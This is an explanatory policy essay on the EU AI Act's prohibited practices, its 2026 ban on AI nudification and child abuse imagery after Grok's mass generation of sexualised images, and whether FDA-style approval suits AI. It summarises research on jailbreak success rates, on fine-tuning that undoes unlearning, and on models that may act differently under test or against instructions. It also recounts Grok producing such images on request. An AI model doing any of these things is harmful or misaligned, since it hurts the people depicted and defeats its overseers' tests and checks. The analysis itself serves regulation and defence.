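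*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), an announcement by Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reports that the agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices by September, in telemarketing and other industries. As of early December 2026, no authority in the EU appears to have fined anyone for breaking the original bans. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

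### Are the bans too narrow?

While legislators were debating the Act, the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The Act instead allows emotion recognition except at work and in education. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, each of the Act's prohibitions covers only very specific cases, because an authority must prove that every condition is met.

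Some organisations have since asked the European Commission to extend the emotion-recognition ban to migration, where an official might use such software on an asylum seeker. Asylum seekers are in at least as weak a position as employees, so the legislators' reason for banning the software at work seems to apply here too. The Commission declined in its May 2026 report, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would give people too little protection. But those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have collected such evidence.

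The same report leaves unclear how many people want more bans. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents to a 2025 consultation proposed new ones, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list.

Supporters of narrow bans can reply that a company needs to know what it may not do, particularly when a mistake could cost 7% of its turnover. The Commission gives the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. A broad ban would also remove useful products. Emotion recognition might help a doctor detect depression, and a broad ban would need exceptions to allow this. The boundaries of those exceptions would also be disputed.

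Some of the bans do provide the certainty claimed for them. A call-centre manager can read Article 5 and see that using AI to monitor staff for anger is illegal. A company designing a persuasive chatbot learns much less from it, because "significant harm" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. So is the "disproportionate" treatment that makes social scoring illegal. The Act's narrowness doesn't help these companies much, because the terms that narrow the bans are the uncertain ones.

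Whether the bans deter companies depends on how likely a fine is as well as how large. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion could save €2 million by illegally monitoring its employees' moods, it would risk a maximum fine of €70 million. In purely financial terms, it would expect to gain from breaking the law if it thought the chance of that fine was below about 3%. If it expected a fine of only €7 million, that threshold would rise to about 29%. Until August 2026, the chance of any fine under the Act was close to zero.

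Some companies will have obeyed anyway, out of principle or for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. A company that drops a plan to monitor its employees' moods has little reason to announce it, so the lack of fines so far could reflect either widespread compliance or widespread undetected breaches.

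## How can a law ban one capability of a general-purpose model?

A law can forbid companies to sell a general-purpose model unless they have done enough to prevent users from accessing the capability. The EU took this approach in the newest part of Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, often called "nudification", and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The ban outlaws apps built to undress people in photographs, but it allows a general-purpose image model if its safeguards are good enough. For such models, the ban therefore works as a performance standard.

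### From Grok to Article 5

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image-making to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

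The Commission's 2025 guidelines expected providers to guard against foreseeable misuse of their systems for a prohibited purpose (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act*, 2025), but making sexual images of people wasn't a prohibited purpose under the original Article 5. The EU was amending the Act at the time, mainly to postpone its high-risk rules. Parliament and the member states' governments each proposed adding a ban, and they agreed on the whole package on 7 May 2026 (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026).

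### What the text forbids

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two prohibitions. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The second prohibition has an exception where national law recognises a lawful reason for producing the material, such as a criminal investigation or a test of whether a system complies with the ban.

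Both prohibitions apply to sale and to use, but a further paragraph limits them. Selling a system is illegal in two situations:

- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

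Using a system is illegal only if the deployer, meaning the organisation or professional using it, does so for the purpose of making such material. The table applies these rules to three invented cases.

| Case | Does Article 5 forbid selling the system? | Does it forbid this use? |
|---|---|---|
| A website operator runs an app designed to undress people without consent | Yes | Yes |
| A furniture shop draws sofas with a general image model that has no working safeguards | Yes | No |
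| A website operator gets past the adequate safeguards of a general image model to make sexual images of a singer | No | Yes |

The law does not forbid the capability itself in any of these cases. The legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make such images. A company may therefore train and even sell a model that could produce them, as long as the safeguards work.

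Grok as it was in early January 2026 would probably have failed the test for general-purpose systems. Users got the images by asking for them in plain words, so the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and any safeguards it had were clearly not working. But many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis, and the preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The ban would therefore not cover a large share of the images that caused the outcry.

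The ban on use also has a gap, because the Act doesn't cover private, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an AI tool at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph doesn't breach Article 5. Article 5 still applies to the company that supplied the tool, but the teenager's conduct has to be dealt with under criminal law.

### Apps built for the purpose

Purpose-built apps are the easiest case legally, since nobody has to measure anything, but enforcing a ban on them is much harder. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that a new user of such a service needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few images are free. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026),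 though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

The fines may not deter small nudification sites. Larger companies face a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A site with a turnover of €2 million a year would risk at most €140,000, or about 26 days' revenue. An order to shut down would hurt the business more, but only if the authority could find the owner.

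For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members were in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place links to AI tools beside a politician's portrait or biography. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, but EU law places its strongest duties on the largest platforms.

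The Commission has started with companies it can reach under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On the day the ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). It used that law because the AI Act's ban is aimed at the people who supply and use the tools. The authorities that enforce the rest of Article 5 also enforce the ban, and victims can go directly to court.

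### How good is "adequate"?

How the new bans apply to a general-purpose model depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable and adequate". The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Like its earlier guidelines, they will not bind the Court of Justice. The legislators gave their own explanation in the preamble, which isn't binding either, but judges use it to interpret the law.

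According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they both "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. Because the second condition concerns results, a company that copies the best safeguards in the industry still breaks the law if they don't work on its own model. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical modification. A provider that learns of misuse must take reasonable steps to correct it, much as a carmaker must remedy a defect it discovers after sale.

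The preamble lists measures a provider could use, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive customers. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) summarises the rule for providers as a ban on entering the EU market without adequate safeguards. That is a fair summary, and it could equally describe a product-safety law.

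AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, argued for this structure before the deal. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that users will never get past a safeguard. It argues that if providers were liable for every possible use of their products, every capable image model would be illegal, including those whose makers had tried hardest to prevent misuse. The brief therefore proposes punishing only providers who fail to install adequate safeguards or to act on misuse. If someone else strips out the safeguards and builds a new product, that person would be liable instead of the original developer.

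They also wanted every app and general-purpose model to get real people's consent before editing images of them, with exceptions for art and satire. The legislators did not go that far. Under the preamble, a provider should build in a way to collect consent only if the system is meant for making intimate images.

Nobody has defined how safe the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Those are different levels of safety, and neither is expressed as a number. A hypothetical service might receive 10 million image-editing requests a day, with one in 1,000 for forbidden material. The company could set its filter in two ways.

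| Setting | Forbidden requests stopped | Forbidden images made per day | Lawful requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 99% | 100 | about 50,000 (0.5%) |
| Strict | 99.9% | 10 | about 300,000 (3%) |

A company could call the moderate setting reliable because it stops 99% of attempts, but a victim could object that it still lets through 36,500 images a year. The text does not specify which setting is enough, and the company could lose up to 7% of its turnover if a court sides with the victim.

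The vagueness is defensible because safeguards for image models are improving quickly, and a figure chosen in 2026 might soon be too lax, or impossible for a new kind of model to meet. In Kaplow's terms, the legislators chose a standard over a rule because they expected to know more later. But his analysis also suggests that a standard becomes more expensive as cases multiply, and many companies offer image generators that raise the same question. The Commission could save these companies a lot of spending on legal advice by naming a test and a pass mark in the final guidelines.

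### Why a model has no switch for this

Tesla could delete its rolling stop because engineers had written it as a separate feature with its own conditions. But an image model has no separate code for nudification that an engineer could delete. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the network turns descriptions into convincing pictures. The weights that produce nudified images also help to draw skin, cloth and shadows in every picture of a person.

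The forbidden ability depends on other abilities that are useful. An app that shows a customer in a different coat has to work out the shape of the body underneath. The preamble mentions virtual try-on and medical applications as lawful uses. A model can also combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce a kind of picture that was not in its training data.

Consent is a further difficulty because one of two identical pictures can be legal and the other illegal, depending on whether the person shown agreed. A filter can't detect consent from the picture. It can only estimate whether the picture is realistic, sexual and of a real person, so a cautious provider will block all such pictures, including those the law allows. Child abuse material doesn't raise this problem because consent is irrelevant, but a filter still has to estimate age from appearance.

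### Removing the ability or blocking it

Developers can try to keep a model from learning an ability, weaken that ability after training, teach the model not to use it, or check the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the careful measurements of these methods come from language models and dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, so they are only a rough guide to image models.

Filtering the training data means deleting the relevant examples before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the data for several language models and found no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, far more than models protected by other methods. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information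 supplied in the conversation.

Anthropic's researchers got a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They tested models on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering the pretraining data lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

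Filtering an image model's training data can damage related abilities. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in 2022. The company then found that its filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing people. It loosened the filter for the next version a few weeks later. A developer who discovers such a mistake after training has to pay for more training to correct it.

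Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it to do badly on one subject while keeping its performance on others. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) cut one model's score on questions related to biological weapons from 64% to 31%, close to what guessing would achieve. The model's average score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one percentage point, but its score in virology, which overlaps with the targeted subject, fell much more.

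The effects of unlearning have not lasted well. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the best methods they tested. These methods seem to mostly hide knowledge and leave it in the weights. The preamble doesn't include unlearning among its examples of safeguards, although the list is open-ended.

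With refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. The model keeps the underlying ability, and it sometimes declines harmless requests that look similar. Refusal training stops casual misuse with little effort, which would have mattered a great deal in the Grok case, but it works poorly against people who are trying to defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 artificially generated attacks succeeded against a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had refusal training but no filters.

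The same researchers then added filters, separate programs that check each request and answer. The success rate dropped to 4.4%. The filters needed about 24% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the filters, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a newer version that needs far less computing power and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

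Other filters have done much worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters and special training, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported failure rates near zero. A provider's own figure is therefore of little use to a regulator applying Article 5 unless the testers tried as hard as a real abuser would.

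Filters probably work better against nudification than against weapons research. A program can inspect a finished picture before anyone sees it, and nudity is easier to recognise than a dangerous step in a chemistry answer. A provider that runs its own service can also improve the filter quickly and close the accounts of people who keep trying to make such pictures.

### Open weights

All of those advantages depend on the provider running the model. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The provider then can't watch for abuse or update copies that people already have.

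| Safeguard | Main cost to other abilities | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Can weaken related abilities, such as drawing people | Lasts longest, because the knowledge has to be taught again |
| Unlearning | Weakens neighbouring subjects | A little further training can undo it |
| Refusal training | Some harmless requests refused | Further training can undo it |
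| Filters on requests and output | Some harmless requests blocked | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |

People already adapt open image models on a large scale. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the variants, and many variants were intended for making sexual images.

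Article 5 covers anyone who makes and supplies such a variant for that purpose, as well as any business that builds a nudification app on an open model. It is much less clear when it covers the company that published the original weights. The prohibition applies to an AI "system", and under the AI Act's original preamble, a model alone is a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds something like a user interface. But the new preamble mentions open-source releases in discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

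If it does reach them, the dispute will be about what counts as a "significant technical modification". Leaving out a separate filter is hardly a modification, so a developer who relied on one would probably lack adequate safeguards. Retraining a model for thousands of steps is surely significant. Retraining it for sixteen steps might or might not be, depending on whether a court looks at the effort involved or at the change in what the model does.

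Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann worry that overregulation would endanger open-source development, and they would not hold developers liable if they took reasonable precautions. Their position is persuasive when removing the safeguards takes real skill and work. It is weaker when the developer could have predicted that thousands of people would remove them within days. The person they would hold liable instead may be anonymous and outside the EU, and the developer was the last party who could have prevented the harm. For an open release, filtering the training data is the only one of these safeguards with good evidence that it lasts, and the developer has to choose it before training begins.

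## How does drug approval set a standard before sale, and would it work for AI?

A company that sells an image model in the EU decides for itself whether its safeguards against nudification are adequate, though an authority can later disagree. American drug law instead requires a company to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among the public supporters of a similar system for frontier AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system in detail.

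### How the FDA got its veto

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of the strep throat drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining 234 gallons.

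Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not evidence that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Around 1960, pregnant women in many countries took a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands had babies with severely malformed limbs. Few of the babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to clear the drug. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety and gave the FDA 180 days to review each application. They also ended a rule in the 1938 law that let a company sell a drug if the FDA did not object in time. As a result, an overworked FDA now delays useful drugs, whereas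 under the old rule it would have let dangerous ones through.

### From the laboratory to the label

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. An ethics board must also approve it, and the volunteers must give informed consent. Trials usually have three phases.

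| Stage | What the company or the FDA wants to know | Share of drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: about 20 to 100 people | What dose is tolerable | 52% |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work | 29% |
| Phase 3: about 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it does better than a placebo or an existing treatment | 58% |
| FDA review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 91% |

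The percentages come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and its partners. Multiplied together, they give 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Those that succeeded took ten and a half years on average. The FDA's review is a small part of that time, since the agency aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it.

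The FDA turns down few applications because companies abandon most weak drugs before applying. The standard therefore mainly keeps off the market drugs that the agency never formally judges. Developing a drug is also expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya et al., 2024) estimates that a company spends $173 million on a typical new drug, $516 million when drugs that fail are included, and $879 million when the cost of tying up the money for years is added.

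To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" of its effect, which the 1962 law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In these investigations, researchers usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison group and decide in advance what to measure. The FDA long asked for two such trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with confirming evidence.

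The FDA then weighs benefit against risk for a particular use. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, the drug that had caused the birth defects, for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. A drug's label lists the approved use, the dose and the warnings, and the company may advertise the drug only for that use. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, known as off-label uses. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that about one in five American prescriptions for common drugs was off-label, and that most of these had little scientific support.

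Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If five million people take the drug, up to 5,000 could be hurt. Companies must report the harms they hear about, and the FDA can demand further studies, change the label or withdraw approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after selling it for five years, because a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

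### Approving a useless drug or losing a good one

The FDA can approve a drug that doesn't work or keep patients from one that does. Requiring more evidence makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach the final trials and half of them work. A typical trial wrongly favours a useless drug 2.5% of the time and detects a useful one 90% of the time.

| Evidence the FDA requires | Useful drugs approved, out of 500 | Useless drugs approved, out of 500 |
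|---|---|---|
| One successful trial | 450 | 12 or 13 |
| Two successful trials | 405 | Fewer than 1 |

The second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but also rejects 45 good ones. That trade-off could be reasonable for a headache pill but terrible for a drug that treats a fatal disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that for pancreatic cancer the FDA should accept about ten times the usual risk of approving an ineffective drug, because patients lose little by trying a drug that fails.

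The FDA can also calculate this false-pass rate, which the regulator in the earlier worked example had to estimate by testing systems already known to be unsafe. It can do so because trial participants are assigned to groups at random. If the drug does nothing, any difference between the two groups is due to chance, and statisticians know how often chance produces a difference of a given size. The rate applies to the drug's effect on what the trial measured and doesn't cover side effects too rare to appear.

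Deaths among patients waiting for a good drug usually go unnoticed, as would deaths caused by a ban on airbags. AIDS was an exception. In the 1980s, patients who knew which drugs they were waiting for protested outside the FDA, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route called accelerated approval.

### Makena, approved early and withdrawn late

A company can get accelerated approval by showing that its drug has an effect on an intermediate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" (American Pharmaceutical Review, *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena*). It must then confirm the benefit in another trial while the drug is on sale.

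Makena was an injection for women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial in which 36% of about 300 women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of about 150 who received a placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a sign that babies would be healthier.

In the follow-up trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on the placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and the drug group's babies were no healthier. The drug's defenders pointed out that most of the women were in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk than those in the original trial. But the original placebo group had an unusually high rate of early births, which may have made the drug look more effective than it was. The FDA also found no group of women who clearly benefited.

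According to The Hospitalist, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the hearing took place in October 2022. In April 2023, about four years after the follow-up trial failed, the FDA announced that Makena and its generic versions could no longer lawfully be sold. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced off the market a drug approved on promising early data. Other companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made its intention clear. Patients had been risking side effects including blood clots and depression for an unproven benefit.

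The company had to persuade the FDA before it could start selling Makena in 2011. From 2019 the burden of proof was in effect on the FDA, which could not remove the drug without completing a long procedure against the company. California's DMV avoided this problem with Waymo because it could restrict the cars before holding the hearing. In 2022 Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawal and let the FDA require companies to start the follow-up trial before accelerated approval.

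### Banning one use of a legal device

The FDA can also ban medical devices but rarely does. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts the agency's 2020 ban on certain electric shock devices as its third, after prosthetic hair fibres in 1983 and powdered gloves in 2016.

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe disabilities, some of whom have blinded themselves or broken their own bones. It makes a device that shocks the wearer's skin to interrupt self-injury or aggression. The FDA found that the shocks could cause burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Studies showed that the shocks stopped the behaviour when they were given, but the evidence that they reduced it in the long term was inconclusive. The Center said that some of its patients had not responded to anything else, and Massachusetts requires a court to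 approve the treatment for each patient.

The FDA banned shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but left them legal for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. In July 2021, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the ban in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. One provision of the law lets the FDA ban a device that poses an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", but another forbids the agency to interfere with a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition. The court reasoned that because the devices were still legally marketed for other purposes, the FDA could not stop doctors from using them for self-injury.

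The FDA had argued that the power to ban a device completely must include the power to ban some of its uses. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and compared the case to drug law, where the attorney general may ban some substances outright but not particular uses that states regard as legitimate medicine. On this reading, the FDA could have protected the Center's patients only by also banning the devices for smokers, a use it had not argued against. Chief Judge Srinivasan dissented. In December the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won't Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021).

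Congress changed the law the following year, and the FDA may now ban a device for specific intended uses, as ANCOR's *FDA Proposes Ban on Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024) explains. The agency proposed the ban again in March 2024, when about 50 people had treatment plans that included the device, according to the Administration for Community Living's *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices*. FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal to Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) gives a main cost estimate of $4.59 million a year, or roughly $92,000 for each of those people, mostly because they might have to move to another facility.

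Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the FDA's agenda listed a final rule for May. The agency missed that date and suggested November instead, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. The FDA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, more than ten years after it first proposed the ban.

A ban on one use is therefore not always quick, even when there is only one known user. Tesla gave up its rolling stop within days, but the Center went to court, and the FDA had to show both that the device was dangerous and that it had the power to act. It had to show the latter because of how the statute was drafted. A legislature that wants a regulator to forbid one use of a product with many uses has to say so clearly, as the EU did in Article 5.

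### Carpenter's doubts about an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA's methods would suit frontier AI badly. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, and they see four places where the fit is weak.

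The regulated AI product is hard to define, because it could be the trained model, the model with its filters and tools, or an app that another company builds on it. The harms are also very uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how often a known kind of injury occurs, but regulators of frontier AI may not know which injuries to look for. The harms can also spread to people who never used the product. Finally, many parties contribute to what a model does, whereas one company is normally responsible for a drug.

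Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval. They recommend first learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, since an approval regime is only as good as the experiments it requires.

*Certified Safe*, which appeared in the same month, is more hopeful. It bases its proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. Before training a model above a large computing threshold, a developer would need authorisation based on its security measures and its forecasts of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that specific model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its release.

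This answers part of the objection about uncertainty, because the regulator can add requirements as it learns what a particular model can do. According to the proposal, approval is also practical because few companies can afford to train such models and they follow similar steps. But the main challenges it lists include writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them, which are close to Carpenter and Ezell's initial doubts.

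The aviation precedent is weaker than the proposal suggests. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The plane's flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and Boeing had not made clear to the officials reviewing the software how much control it had. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed 67 people, though the aircraft's design was not the main problem.

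In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing advanced models for a different reason. They argue that licensing would leave the market to a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect very many people. Drug licensing carries less of this risk because a flaw in one medicine doesn't spread to others.

### A molecule stays the same and a model doesn't

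A pill sold ten years after approval contains the same molecule that patients took in the trials, but an AI company may retrain its model, change its hidden instructions or connect it to new tools several times a year. If approval took ten months and the company produced a new version every three, it would have three newer versions by the time the regulator ruled on the original. The US government reviewed some frontier models in 2026, but a review of one version may not be valid for the next.

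The FDA has a partial answer, developed for medical devices that contain AI. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

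Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the company retrain the software once a year on scans from new hospitals. The company would test each new version on 2,000 scans the software had not seen, and release it only if the version found at least 95% of the collapsed lungs and raised a false alarm on no more than 10% of the healthy ones. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the old one. If the company wanted the software to find tumours too, it would have to apply again, because a plan covers only changes that keep the device within its intended use.

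This works because the job stays fixed while the software improves. A frontier developer could write a similar plan for a routine change, such as an update to the filter that blocks questions about weapons. But developers usually train a new model so that it can do things the old one couldn't, and nobody can agree in advance on a test for an unforeseen ability.

Frequent updates also give a company more chances to pass by luck. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and a company submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A regulator would have to count the failed attempts and use fresh test material. Drug regulators do this in part by requiring companies to register their trials and disclose the results.

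### One stated use or thousands

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefit against its risk because the manufacturer applies to sell it for a specific disease. A model that writes code, tutors children and answers medical questions has no single benefit to weigh against its risks. A regulator could test each use separately, but would never finish. It could instead test only for the gravest harms, as *Certified Safe* in effect suggests, and let buyers decide whether the model is useful. That would resemble the 1938 drug law, which required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness.

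Such a test would treat two equally risky models the same, even if one was far more useful. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it accepts side effects in a cancer treatment that it would not accept in a cold remedy.

In off-label use, doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose that the regulator didn't examine. Their training and the risk of losing their licence provide some protection. Most people who put a chatbot to a new use have no such training or licence. However, a company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous uses and block them, which a drug company can't do once a pharmacist has handed over the pills.

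Federal health officials are considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI, and some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a device that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products and is supposed to leave the practice of medicine alone, but such a device makes the two hard to separate. In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

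### Patients and attackers

Drug trials can predict what will happen after approval because the patients in them resemble later patients, and nobody is trying to make the treatment fail. Attackers, however, look for cases where an AI safeguard fails. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. The attacker can then publish the method, and the next person will succeed on the first try, whereas a side effect in one patient doesn't make the same side effect more likely in another.

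Trials before approval can miss harms that arise from how people use a drug once it is on sale. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label stating that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. The trials had measured pain relief in patients who swallowed the tablets whole, so they were unlikely to reveal that people who wanted the full dose at once would crush them. In 2010, the manufacturer introduced a version that was harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin.

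A pill also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's engines did. Random assignment, the FDA's most valuable tool, can separate the effect of a treatment from chance, but it cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only outside the trial.

A regulator could imitate attackers by hiring people to try to break a model's safeguards before release. This is far better than asking ordinary users to try the model, but the results are harder to interpret than a drug trial's. If 50 skilled testers fail, the regulator knows that the safeguards resisted those people, using those methods, for that length of time, but it can't calculate how well they would resist someone with a better method.

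### Harm before release

An unapproved drug can hurt almost nobody while it sits in a company's freezer, but a dangerous AI model might cause harm before anyone outside the company is allowed to use it. Someone could steal the weights, or the company could use the model on its own systems, where the model might make mistakes or act against instructions. *Certified Safe* lists undeclared internal use as one of the main ways a company could avoid the scheme it proposes, and treats theft as a reason to regulate development from the start.

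A stolen AI model is also harder to recover than a dangerous drug, because one copy of its weights is enough to make any number of others. In 1937, FDA inspectors could seize what was left of the poisonous sulfanilamide, and what had already been used could not be copied.

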